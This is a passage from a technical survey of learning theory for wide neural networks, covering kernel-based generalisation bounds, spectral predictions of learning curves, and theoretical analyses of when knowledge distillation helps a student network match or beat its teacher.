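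If R sets the size of the neighbourhood, the resulting bound is, up to constants,

(training loss of the best linearised network within R) + LR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n)

A larger R allows a better fit but raises the second term. The theorem requires a width of order n⁷, times a polynomial in R and L. If R is just large enough to fit the labels, the bound becomes L√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n), up to logarithmic factors, though Cao and Gu do not work out the width this requires. A classifier only has to get the signs right, so y can also be replaced with whichever targets make the bound smallest, provided each has the same sign as its label and an absolute value of at least 1.

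Training every layer adds a term to the kernel matrix K, which can only lower yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the vector of labels. In the two-point example, replacing H with Θ lowers this quantity from 2.93 to 1.33 for the labels (1, 1) and from 6.31 to 4 for the labels (1, −1). The comparison is less informative about the final bounds, whose constants also depend on the scale of the kernel.

Cao and Gu computed √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) for a five-layer network that separates handwritten 3s from 8s. The value was small for true labels, rose as they flipped more labels, and could exceed 1 when half were flipped. This calculation leaves out the factor L and the hidden constants and logarithms, so it shows how the bound scales but does not guarantee an error rate, although Cao and Gu call the bounds informative on real data. Ji and Zhu's bound for distilled students, covered in the next section, replaces the distance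 with an angle.

### Predicting average risk

A worst-case bound must hold for every function in a class, so it can be far above the risk of a typical trained network. In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) instead used methods from statistical physics to estimate the average risk over random training sets. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) derived a simpler form of that estimate.

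Both start by splitting the kernel into eigenfunctions, which play the same role for the whole data distribution as eigenvectors do for the training set:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_i λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′)

The functions φ_i are mutually orthogonal over the data distribution, and each has a mean square of 1. The target function is a sum Σ_i b_i φ_i. For kernel regression that fits the training labels exactly, find the number c for which

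Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + c) = n

and write ℓ_i for the ith term of this sum. Simon and colleagues call ℓ_i the learnability of φ_i. It is the fraction of that component which the prediction recovers on average. The average squared error on new, equally noisy labels is then approximately

[n/(n − Σ_i ℓ_i²)] × [Σ_i (1 − ℓ_i)² b_i² + noise variance]

Suppose a kernel has ten eigenvalues of 81 and 110 eigenvalues of 1, and there are 20 training examples. Then c = 9, because the ten large components have learnability 81/90 = 0.9, the others have 1/10 = 0.1, and 10 × 0.9 + 110 × 0.1 = 20. The factor in front is 20/(20 − 9.2) = 1.85. If the target is one of the ten large components, the predicted risk without noise is 1.85 × 0.1² = 0.019. If it is one of the small components, the risk is 1.85 × 0.9² = 1.5, which is worse than the risk of 1 from predicting zero everywhere.

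For the easy target, the norm-based bound is much weaker than the spectral prediction. The label cost is at most 1/81 and the average of Θ(x, x) is 920, so the bound on the mean absolute error is about 2√(920/(81 × 20)) = 1.5. The spectral formula predicts a root-mean-square error of 0.14. It is also less sensitive to noise, multiplying the noise variance by 1.85 in this example.

Simon and colleagues prove that when kernel regression fits the data exactly, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to n. A kernel can therefore become better at some functions only by becoming worse at others. In a small test with ten points on a circle, the sum was also approximately n for wide trained networks. The risk formula is less rigorously established, because its derivation replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian variables. Experiments support this step,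 but Simon and colleagues describe it as nonrigorous.

The spectral approach also predicts the order in which a network learns. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Bordelon and colleagues found that a network needs about d examples to start learning the linear part of the target, about d² for the quadratic part, about d³ for the cubic part, and so on. With d = 100, these are roughly 100, 10,000 and a million examples. Their predictions closely matched simulations on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

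The formula requires the eigenfunctions, which are hard to obtain for real images. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) approximated them with polynomials computed from the covariance of the data. They proved that the approximation holds for Gaussian data, and found that real images, including those in ImageNet, are often close enough to Gaussian for the approximation to predict the risk at different sample sizes.

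### Faster rates in 2025 and 2026

The bounds based on label cost shrink no faster than 1/√n. Three recent results give faster rates for deep networks if the data meet certain conditions.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, assume that the initial gradients separate the two classes with a margin. This means that some displacement of length 1 gives every training example an output with the correct sign and a size of at least the margin. The lowest label cost of any targets with the correct signs is 1/margin². In the two-point example, the margins are 0.87 for (1, 1) and 0.5 for (1, −1), so 1/margin² is again 1.33 and 4.

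Their bound on the logistic loss, averaged over the course of training, is of order L⁶/(n × margin²). Removing the square root makes the bound much smaller when n is large. For example, at n = 10,000, 50/n is 0.005, while √(50/n) is 0.07. But the bound also grows with depth. For three layers L⁶ is 729, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller than Cao and Gu's only above about three million examples.

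Li and colleagues checked the rate on an artificial task in which the label depends on two of d coordinates and the theory predicts an error proportional to d²/n. Networks with 128 hidden units had a test error of about 0.15d²/n. This was a limited test, because the networks had only two layers and there are just 64 possible inputs when d = 6.

For regression with noisy labels, the natural quantity to bound is the excess risk, the risk minus that of the best possible function. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, proved a rate of n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) for deep ReLU networks, up to logarithmic factors. Here β measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel. It is the power for which Σ_i b_i²/λ_i^(2β) stays finite, so β = 1/2 corresponds to a label cost that stays bounded as noiseless examples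 accumulate. The eigenvalues fall roughly as i^(−1/γ), with γ between 0 and 1.

The rate comes from stopping training when two sources of error are equal. After T steps with a constant step size, the part of the target not yet learned contributes about 1/T^(2β) to the error, and the noise already fitted contributes about T^γ/n. These are equal at T = n^(1/(2β+γ)). With β = 1/2, γ = 1 and n = 10,000, the best time to stop is of order 100 steps, when both terms are about 0.01. Training ends long before the network fits the noise, which avoids the problem that the 5% of flipped labels caused above.

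Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, reached the same rate for smooth activation functions. The required widths are very different:

| Result | Task and network | Error, up to logarithms | Sufficient width, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Classification, deep ReLU | L⁶/(n × margin²) | n³L¹⁶d/margin⁸ |
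| Zhou and colleagues (ReLU) | Regression, deep ReLU | n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) | the larger of L²²d³n^(7/(2β+γ)) and L¹⁴n^((6β+12)/(2β+γ)) |
| Zhou and colleagues (smooth) | Regression, deep smooth | n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) | C^L d n^((2β+4)/(2β+γ)) |

Here d is the input dimension and C is a constant that depends on the activation function. For β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the error is of order n^(−1/2), and the width grows as n^7.5 for ReLU but n^2.5 for smooth activations. The ReLU exponent is three times as large because the squared gap between the network and the infinite-width kernel predictor shrinks as 1/m in the smooth proof but only as 1/m^(1/3) in the ReLU proof. However, the ReLU result depends polynomially on depth, while the smooth one contains the exponential factor C^L. Neither regression proof needs a positive lower bound on λ_min.

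In high dimensions, eigenvalue decay does little to improve the rate. For a two-layer ReLU network with inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere, the eigenvalues decay as i^(−d/(d−1)), so γ = (d − 1)/d, which is 0.999 for images of 28 by 28 pixels. A rate much faster than n^(−1/2) therefore requires a smoother target. With β = 1, for example, the rate is about n^(−2/3).

These regression rates are minimax-optimal, meaning that no method can achieve a better rate for every target with the same β and γ. Since the kernel defines both numbers, the rates are optimal only over targets that are smooth as measured by the kernel. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) considers targets built by composing simple functions, as the layers of a network do. For a class of such targets with depth L and layers of width w, the best possible squared error is between order Lw²/n and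 L²w²/n, up to logarithmic factors, when the noise and the target have comparable size. The paper concludes that the neural tangent kernel is exponentially sub-optimal for learning compositional functions.

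## A risk bound for a distilled student

The bounds in the previous section apply to networks trained on labels, which may follow no learnable rule. A distilled student has an easier task, because its target is the output of another function. If the student can represent that function, its error depends on how closely it can match the function after training on n examples. Ji and Zhu bounded this error for wide networks by extending a result about linear classifiers.

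### A linear student

*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) studies a teacher and a student that are both linear. The teacher gives an input x the logit w_*·x, where w_* is a fixed vector of d weights, and classifies x by the sign of that logit. The student computes w·x. It starts from w = 0 and trains on the teacher's soft labels by gradient flow until it converges.

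Suppose the teacher's weights are (3, 4) and the only training input is (1, 1). The teacher's logit is 7, so the student's two weights must add up to 7. Many pairs do, including (7, 0), but gradient descent moves the weights only along the training input, so the student ends at (3.5, 3.5). This is the point on the line through (1, 1) closest to the teacher's weights, called their projection onto that line. The angle between the student's weights and the teacher's is about 8°. A second training input in any other direction would let the student recover (3, 4) exactly.

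Phuong and Lampert proved that this holds in general. With at least d examples, the student recovers the teacher's weights. With fewer, it learns the projection of those weights onto the span of the training inputs (all weighted sums of those inputs). An extra example can only enlarge the span, so it never increases the angle between student and teacher, which is not guaranteed when training on hard labels.

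From this they derived a bound on the transfer risk, the probability that student and teacher classify a new input differently. Let p(θ) be the probability that a random input makes an angle of at least θ with the line through the teacher's weights. For fewer than d examples and any angle β up to 90°, the expected transfer risk is at most

p(β) + p(90° − β)ⁿ

The term p(β) covers new inputs close to the teacher's decision boundary, and the proof counts them all as errors. On any other new input, the student agrees with the teacher if at least one training input lies within 90° − β of the teacher's line. Training on that input alone would bring the student within 90° − β of the teacher, and adding more examples keeps it there. The angles from the new input to the teacher and from the teacher to the student then add up to less than 90°, so the student's output has the right sign. The other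 term is the probability that all n training inputs lie too far from the teacher's line.

If the angles are spread evenly between 0° and 90°, a good choice of β gives a bound of (1 + ln n)/n, or 5.6% for 100 examples. If the data leave a gap around the decision boundary, the bound can fall exponentially with n.

The result depends on gradient descent converging to the projection. Phuong and Lampert trained students to separate handwritten 0s from 1s, then changed the students' weights by adding a random component perpendicular to all 100 training images. The altered students still fitted the soft labels perfectly, but they tended to disagree with the teacher more on new images as the added component grew.

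### The logit that a wide student learns

Ji and Zhu also consider two classes, but their student is a wide network and its loss mixes soft and hard labels. Write z for the student's logit, z_t for the teacher's, y for the true label (0 or 1), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) for the probability that corresponds to a logit. The loss on one example is

ρ H(σ(z_t/T), σ(z/T)) + (1 − ρ) H(y, σ(z))

where H is the cross-entropy, ρ the soft ratio and T the temperature. If training converges, the student's logit on each training example reaches the value at which the slope of this loss is zero:

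(ρ/T)(σ(z/T) − σ(z_t/T)) + (1 − ρ)(σ(z) − y) = 0

Ji and Zhu call the solution the effective logit. For ρ = 1, it is the teacher's logit. For T = 1, the student's probability is the weighted average ρσ(z_t) + (1 − ρ)y. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the teacher always predicts the correct label. At the teacher's decision boundary, where its probability is 0.5, the hard labels make the student's target jump from 0.45 on the side labeled 0 to 0.55 on the side labeled 1. Without the hard labels, the target would vary smoothly.

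The jump is much larger at a high temperature because this loss omits the factor T² that Hinton and colleagues used to balance the two parts. With ρ = 0.99, the effective logit jumps by 0.04 at T = 1 but by about 2.1 at T = 10, the temperature in Ji and Zhu's main experiment.

### The student as a projection

Ji and Zhu replace the student with its linearised network, f₀(x) + Δw·φ(x), where φ(x) is the parameter gradient at initialisation and Δw is the weight change. They assume that some weight change Δw_* makes this network output the effective logit on every input. They call Δw_* the oracle weight change because finding it would take unlimited data.

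Training has to match the oracle only on the n training inputs. Write φ(X) for the matrix whose columns are the training gradients. The outputs must then change by φ(X)ᵀΔw_*, and the formula for the shortest displacement that achieves this gives

Δŵ = φ(X) Θ⁻¹ φ(X)ᵀ Δw_*

This is the projection of Δw_* onto the span of the training gradients, which is Phuong and Lampert's result with gradients in place of inputs. A linear student recovers the oracle exactly with d examples, but a wide network has far more parameters than training examples, so its student is not guaranteed to do so.

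Because Δŵ is a projection of the oracle Δw_*, the cosine of the angle between them is |Δŵ|/|Δw_*|. At an angle of 18°, the student's weight change Δŵ is 95% as long as Δw_*. The difference Δw_* − Δŵ is perpendicular to Δŵ, so it is still 31% as long as Δw_*.

To account for the untrained network's output f₀, Ji and Zhu assume that another weight change, Δw_z, would make the output zero everywhere, and they measure the student's and the oracle's weight changes from Δw_z. In their experiments, Δw_z was much shorter than Δw_*, so the calculations below ignore Δw_z.

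### The theorem and its proof

Let αₙ be the angle between the student's direction, Δŵ − Δw_z, and the oracle's direction, Δw_* − Δw_z, after training on n examples. Let p(β) be the probability that the gradient φ(x) of a new input makes an angle greater than β with the line through the oracle's direction. Theorem 1 of Ji and Zhu is then

transfer risk ≤ p(π/2 − αₙ)

The proof needs only the triangle inequality for angles. The student's output is the inner product of its direction with φ(x), so it is positive when the angle between them is below 90° and negative when it is above. The same holds for the oracle. Take an input to which the oracle gives a positive output, and let θ be the angle between φ(x) and the oracle's direction. The angle between φ(x) and the student's direction is at most θ + αₙ. If θ is below 90° − αₙ, the student's angle is below 90° and its output is positive too. The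 student and the oracle can therefore disagree only when θ lies between 90° − αₙ and 90°. Reversing the oracle's direction gives the same result for negative outputs. The theorem counts every input in this band around the decision boundary as an error.

The band can also be expressed in logits, because the cosine of the angle between φ(x) and the oracle is the effective logit divided by |Δw_*|√Θ(x, x). If Θ(x, x) = 1, |Δw_*| = 20 and αₙ = 18°, the student can disagree with the teacher only where the effective logit is smaller in size than 20 × sin 18° ≈ 6.2. A logit of 6.2 corresponds to a probability of 99.8%, so with pure soft labels the teacher could be 99% confident about every input and the bound would still be 100%.

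### How loose the bound is

Isotropic gradients, which point in every direction with equal probability, allow an exact check. If the angle between student and oracle is still 18°, their outputs depend only on the projection of φ(x) onto the plane containing their two directions. They disagree when this projection falls in either of two opposite 18° wedges. The wedges cover 36° of the full 360°, so the probability of disagreement is 10% in any number of dimensions. *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2014) uses the same rule for uniform inputs, where two linear classifiers disagree with probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°.

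The theorem instead counts every input whose gradient is more than 72° from the oracle's line. In two dimensions, these inputs fill two wedges of 36° each, so the bound is 20%. It then grows with the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | True disagreement | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 31% |
| 10 | 10% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 10% | about 100% |

The bound grows because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any fixed line. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes this folklore result precise. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle has a standard deviation of 0.01, so an input falls outside the band only if its cosine exceeds 0.31, or 31 standard deviations.

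The theorem allows for the worst case, in which the missing part of the oracle points along the new input's gradient. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical gradient has almost no component in the direction of the missing part. When the angle between the student and the oracle is small, the bound exceeds the true disagreement by a factor of about √(2πd), or 250 when d = 10,000. The bound falls to 10% only when that angle is within 0.07°, where the student would disagree with the oracle on only 0.04% of inputs.

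Learning from isotropic gradients also takes many examples. The projection keeps on average a fraction n/d of the oracle's squared length, so getting within 18° of the oracle in 10,000 dimensions takes about 9,000 examples. To learn from few examples, a student needs gradients that favour the oracle's direction.

A real network's gradients are not isotropic, but Ji and Zhu found that most of them were still nearly perpendicular to the oracle, even for inputs with only two coordinates. This makes Phuong and Lampert's bound useless for wide networks. If no gradient lies within 45° of the oracle, one of its two terms equals 1 for every choice of β. The bound is weak because it relies on the angle a student could reach with a single example. Ji and Zhu instead use the angle after all n examples, which can be small even when every gradient is almost perpendicular to the oracle. They acknowledge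 that their own bound is also close to 1 for small samples and call a student's ability to generalise from so little data "mysterious".

### What the theorem assumes

Ji and Zhu assume that the student is expressive enough, that its kernel stays fixed and that training converges. Under these assumptions, the student is a projection of an oracle, and the theorem follows from the triangle inequality.

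Expressiveness means that the weight changes Δw_* and Δw_z exist, at least approximately. This is plausible when the target is smooth. It fails in the infinite-width limit when hard labels put a jump into the effective logit, because a finite-length weight change in that limit always produces a continuous function. Approximating the jump more closely takes an ever longer weight change. In the experiments, the length of the student's weight change did not converge as n grew when the loss included hard labels.

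The proofs that the kernel stays fixed and that training converges are for squared loss. Ji and Zhu sketch an extension to their distillation loss in an appendix. They argue that the kernel stays nearly constant whatever the loss, and that the slope of the distillation loss is at least proportional to the distance from the effective logit, so that distance shrinks to zero. For pure soft labels, Plenk and colleagues' theorem on cross-entropy supports this.

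The assumption is false for pure hard labels, so the theorem does not cover a student trained only on true labels, which is the natural comparison for a distilled one. Cross-entropy on labels of 0 and 1 has no minimum at any finite logit, so the effective logit is infinite. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that the kernel of a network trained this way does not stay close to the neural tangent kernel over unlimited training time, however large its finite width.

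In practice, students converge slowly even with soft labels, because cross-entropy becomes very flat where logits are large. In their main experiment, Ji and Zhu multiplied the teacher's logits by 0.3 to help the students converge.

The NeurIPS reviewers of Ji and Zhu's paper questioned how realistic these assumptions are. Two pointed out that people use distillation to obtain small students, whereas the theory needs a very wide one. A student can be smaller than its teacher and still have more parameters than training examples, so the two aims are compatible. But the proofs in the previous section need widths that are often a high power of n, which is too large for any student an engineer would choose for its size. One of the two reviewers also asked for a proof of convergence for the distillation loss. The area chair agreed that the assumptions were unrealistic, but welcomed a theoretical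 step on such an opaque subject.

### Data inefficiency

Since p is expensive to compute, Ji and Zhu introduced a simpler measure of how hard a target is to learn. Data inefficiency is the rate at which the student's weight change lengthens as the number of examples grows:

I(n) = n [ln E|Δŵₙ₊₁| − ln E|Δŵₙ|]

The averages are over random samples and initialisations. I(n) = 0.5 means that 1% more data makes the weight change about 0.5% longer. If the student has already recovered most of the oracle, more data hardly lengthens its weight change and I(n) is close to zero. The main term of the Rademacher bounds in the previous section is proportional to |Δŵ|/√n, so it shrinks with more data only when I(n) is below 0.5.

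Ji and Zhu tested data inefficiency on sums of bell-shaped bumps. It was higher for sums with more bumps and stayed at about 0.8 when they randomly flipped the signs of the targets. In distillation with ρ = 1, it fell steadily as n grew. As they added hard labels, it rose towards a constant value of about 0.5, at which the Rademacher bounds stop improving.

Stopping the teacher's training early lowered data inefficiency. A wide network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, so a teacher stopped early passes on a smoother function. The student can learn this function from fewer examples, but it loses some detail near the class boundary.

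In the experiments with ρ = 1, data inefficiency fell roughly as n^(−b), with b > 0. The weight change then approaches a finite length, and the cosine of αₙ differs from 1 by an amount proportional to n^(−b). For small angles that difference is αₙ²/2, so the angle shrinks as n^(−b/2). The function p was close to linear near 90°, so the bound shrinks at the same rate. Halving the bound takes twice as much data if b = 2 and four times as much if b = 1, which matches the classical rate of 1/√n. Ji and Zhu do not know whether b exceeds 1 in general, because it depends on the experimental settings. The rate is extrapolated from measured curves and is not part of the theorem.

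Ji and Zhu also measured the transfer risk, using linearised students with three hidden layers of 2,048 units and a teacher whose classifications served as the true labels. The transfer risk fell roughly as a power of n, and fastest for pure soft labels. The angle αₙ also shrank fastest for pure soft labels, whereas p changed irregularly with the soft ratio, so the explanation for the faster learning depends on the angle. Because they plotted p and αₙ separately, the experiment tests whether the bound has the right trend, but not whether its value is informative.

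Soft labels also saved data in later experiments with ordinary networks. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only a fraction of the teacher's training set. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, students with a tenth of the data reached 35% accuracy when trained on true labels and 61% when distilled. With all the data, distillation added only two percentage points. Part of the advantage may come from the teacher having seen ten times as many images, which has nothing to do with smoothness. But when Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced the same teacher's soft labels with its top choices, the gains shrank, especially for small fractions of the data, so the softness of the labels also contributes.

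Other measurements fit the theory less well. In *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023) computed a similar quantity, based on yᵀΘ⁻¹y, for a convolutional student that sorted CIFAR-100 images into two groups. With the kernel from the start of training, which Ji and Zhu's theorem relies on, this quantity was as large for the true labels and the fully trained teacher's predictions as it was for random labels. It was smaller for the teacher's predictions than for the true labels after Harutyunyan and colleagues corrected for the predictions' smaller magnitude.

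### When the teacher is wrong

With a perfect teacher, this analysis always favours pure soft labels. When the teacher makes mistakes, hard labels can correct them on individual examples. Suppose T = 1 and the teacher gives the correct class a probability of only 10%. With ρ = 0.9, the student's target for that class is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 19%, still below one half. With ρ = 0.5, it is 55%, so the target favours the correct class. This holds for any ρ up to one half, however wrong the teacher is. When the hard label corrects the teacher in this way, the effective logit and the teacher's logit have opposite signs, and Theorem 1 bounds the student's disagreement with the effective logit, not the teacher's.

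Ji and Zhu also asked when a small share of hard labels turns the student's weights towards those of an oracle for the true labels. They derived a formula for the change in the angle near ρ = 1 and evaluated it for teachers stopped at different points in training. Hard labels helped while the teacher was weak, but began to hurt at about the point where the teacher became more accurate than the best student trained on hard labels.

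That turning point did not appear in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The teacher, a 50-layer residual network, had a test error of 6.97%, compared with 10.48% for an 18-layer student trained from scratch. Yet a student trained with a small share of hard labels did better than one trained on soft labels alone. The formula describes the linearised student's angle, whereas these students were ordinary networks trained on real photographs.

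### Agreement and accuracy

Theorem 1 bounds how often the student disagrees with its teacher. It does not show that the student is more accurate than the same network trained on labels. If the teacher's error rate and the transfer risk add up to 8%, and the label-trained network would err on 6% of inputs, the theorem gives no reason to prefer distillation.

Harutyunyan and colleagues bound the student's actual error for kernel methods, including linearised networks. Their limit is the teacher's risk, plus a penalty for training examples on which the student reproduces the teacher's choice by less than a margin γ, plus a complexity term of about

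2√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y) √(Σᵢ Θ(xᵢ, xᵢ)) / (γn)

and a small term for the randomness of the sample. Here y holds the teacher's soft labels, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The bound makes the effect of temperature easier to see. Softer labels are smaller, which reduces yᵀΘ⁻¹y, but the student's outputs shrink with them, so γ has to shrink as well. Halving every label and the margin leaves the complexity term unchanged. A higher temperature therefore helps only if it also lines the labels up better with the leading eigenvectors of the kernel, which Harutyunyan and colleagues observed in their experiments. Because the teacher's risk is part of the limit, this bound cannot show that a student surpasses its teacher, which the next section takes up.

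*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) bounds the student's generalisation gap without relying on the kernel regime. The bound uses the teacher's gap and a divergence between the two training processes, so the guarantee is again strongest for a student that stays close to its teacher.

Matching the teacher closely is of little use if the teacher has missed part of the task. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analysed a model in which the true outputs depend on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent. Strengthening this factor raised the student's error on the true task but left its error in imitating the teacher exactly the same, so someone who monitored only the distillation loss would not notice the increase.

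Even with an excellent teacher, distillation may lead to the same student as training on labels. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) studied generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, in which the student sees only some of the teacher's input variables. They proved that stochastic gradient descent converges to the same weights whether it trains on the teacher's predictions or on the labels. The distilled student converges with less random scatter, because using the teacher's predictions removes the noise in individual labels from each update. This advantage in speed grows with how much the labels vary for a given input, and is negligible when the labels are nearly deterministic.

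## When a distilled student can beat its teacher

The bounds in the previous section limit how much worse a student can be than its teacher, but they do not explain how a student can be better. In the kernel regime with squared loss, a student trained with the simplest form of distillation cannot beat its teacher.

### Why exact copying gains nothing

If the teacher fits its training labels y exactly, its outputs on the training inputs X equal y, so a student trained on those outputs is trained on the original labels. At the end of training, the student's mean prediction is Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹y, the same as if it had learned from the labels directly. An ensemble is no better as a teacher, because the average of N networks that all output y is y. The student of an infinite ensemble is slightly worse than its teacher, because a single network keeps part of its random initial output. In the earlier two-point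 example, this gives the student's output halfway between the training inputs a standard deviation of 0.12.

Adding new inputs does not help if student and teacher have the same kernel and both start with an output of zero. The teacher's weight change is a weighted sum of the gradients at its own training inputs. In Ji and Zhu's formula, the student's weight change is the projection of the teacher's onto the span of the student's training gradients. If the student trains on the teacher's inputs plus any number of new ones, this span contains the teacher's weight change, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the student's output equals the teacher's on every input.

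With labels (1, 1) in the two-point example, the teacher has kernel weights (2/3, 2/3) and outputs 1.08 at the midpoint. A student that trains on all three points must match three outputs, and it does so with weights (2/3, 2/3, 0), which give the same function as the teacher's.

The result depends on squared loss. A classifier trained with cross-entropy never gives any class a probability of exactly 1, so its soft labels always differ a little from the hard ones. Therefore, the gains that Allen-Zhu and Li observed with teachers of 100% training accuracy do not contradict the result.

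### Regularisation

The argument fails if a penalty stops the teacher from fitting its labels exactly. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies this case for kernel regression. For a linearised network, the penalty adds c times the squared length of the weight change to the loss, as in ridge regression. The prediction becomes Θ(x, X)(Θ + cI)⁻¹y. On the training inputs, this multiplies the part of the labels along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + c). A student trained on the teacher's outputs with the same penalty multiplies that part by the same factor again.

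The two-point example has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Let c = 0.5, and suppose the noiseless labels lie along the first eigenvector, (1, 1), with length 1 (weak signal) or 3 (strong signal). Each observed label contains noise of variance 1. The errors below are the expected squared distance between a model's two outputs and the noiseless labels.

| Model | Factor for 1.5 | Factor for 0.5 | Error, weak signal | Error, strong signal |
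|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| First student | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 2.10 |
| Second student | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 3.20 |
| Third student | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 4.31 |

With the weak signal, the second component is pure noise, and shrinking it reduces the error for two rounds of distillation. After that, the students lose more signal than noise, and the error rises towards 1, the error of a model that always outputs zero. With the strong signal, the teacher already shrinks its outputs too much, so even the first round increases the error.

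Repeated distillation can suppress the weaker component more selectively than a larger penalty on the teacher can. With a single penalty, the ratio between the two factors always stays below 3, the ratio of the eigenvalues. Each round of distillation multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so it reaches 3.4 in the second student. For the weak signal, the best single penalty is about c = 2 and gives an error of 0.55, which is higher than the second student's error.

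Mobahi and colleagues fix the training error that each round must reach and choose c to meet it, instead of keeping c constant. Since the targets shrink each round, c grows until an output of zero meets the requirement and the model collapses. They prove that at least (r − 1)/(λ_max/λ_min) rounds are possible before this happens, where r is the typical size of the labels divided by the typical error allowed. With r = 10 and the eigenvalues above, that is three rounds. If the allowed error is zero, every round returns the same model, as in the no-gain result.

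They also ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on ordinary image classifiers, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over the rounds, accuracy on the original training labels fell, while test accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. Networks that stopped training early, at the same training loss as a distilled network, had different test accuracy, so distillation did not simply reproduce the effect of early stopping.

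Since pure distillation only adds shrinkage, it can correct a penalty that is too small but not one that is too large. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this precise for ridge regression with random Gaussian inputs and a student that sees only new inputs. The teacher's best penalty is the noise variance times the number of input dimensions per training example, which is 0.25 for a noise variance of 0.5 and two examples per dimension. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, no student with an ordinary ridge penalty can beat it. If the teacher's penalty is below that value, a student with more examples than dimensions can always beat it by using a small enough penalty. A student with fewer examples than dimensions needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

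Mixing in the true labels removes this restriction. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, weight the teacher's outputs by ξ and the labels by 1 − ξ, where ξ can be any number, including a negative one. The student's prediction is (1 − ξ) times the teacher's plus ξ times that of a student trained only on the teacher's outputs. A positive ξ adds shrinkage, and a negative ξ reduces it. They prove that the best ξ makes the student strictly better than the teacher whenever the slope of the teacher's risk with respect to its penalty is not zero. For the strong signal in the table, the best ξ is −0.38, which lowers the error from 1.38 to 1.32. On real data, they found that the best ξ lay between 0 and 1 for only a narrow range of penalties, although practitioners usually keep ξ within those limits.

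This guarantee does not cover a teacher that already has its best penalty, where the slope is zero. Dang and colleagues give a separate condition under which self-distillation beats even the best ridge teacher. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) report in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* that, compared with a single round, several rounds can cut the excess risk of linear regression by a factor as large as the input dimension. On real regression tasks, repeated self-distillation reduced the mean squared error by up to 47%.

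### Targets that suit the student's kernel

Distillation can also help by replacing the labels with targets that are easier to fit with the student's kernel. Harutyunyan and colleagues call yᵀΘ⁻¹y the supervision complexity of the targets y. Their bound from the previous section also applies to a student trained on the true labels if we drop the teacher's risk and replace the complexity of the teacher's outputs with that of the labels.

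Suppose there are 10,000 examples, Θ(x, x) = 1, and the true labels of +1 and −1 have a complexity of 400. Leaving out small terms, the bound on the label-trained student's error is 2√(400/10,000) = 40%. Suppose also that the teacher errs on 5% of inputs, and its soft outputs all have absolute value at least 0.8 and a complexity of 36. The bound on the distilled student's error is then 5% + 2√(36/10,000)/0.8 = 20%. Distillation halves the bound here, but only because the teacher's outputs are assumed to be much simpler than the labels. The distilled student's bound stays above the teacher's 5% error however simple those outputs are.

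Harutyunyan and colleagues used the idea to design a training procedure they call online distillation. Because a network's outputs become more complex as it trains, they saved the teacher at many points during training and had the student copy the saved versions in order. On CIFAR-100, the teacher reached 72% accuracy. A small convolutional student reached 47% when trained on the true labels, 60% when it copied only the finished teacher, and 66% with online distillation.

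On a simpler task, dividing the same photographs into two groups, some students did beat the teacher. A 20-layer student using squared loss reached 76.1% accuracy when trained on the true labels, 77.4% when trained to copy the finished 56-layer teacher, and 78.4% with online distillation. The teacher reached 77.9%. This 0.5-point lead is small for an average of three runs, and no student beat a 110-layer teacher that reached 78.4%. Across the experiments, a student's final accuracy rose with the similarity between its tangent kernel and the teacher's at the end of training. Its agreement with the teacher on the training images was not clearly related to accuracy. In the infinite-width limit, a student's kernel cannot move towards its teacher's, so supervision complexity under a fixed kernel is at best part of the explanation.

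### A student with a better kernel

A student whose kernel suits the task better than the teacher's can beat the teacher even when distillation contributes nothing. In the earlier example of two points on a line, suppose the true value at the midpoint is 10. A teacher whose kernel falls off quickly predicts 8 there, and a student whose kernel falls off slowly predicts 9.9. The student would have learned the same function directly from the labels, because the teacher fits them exactly.

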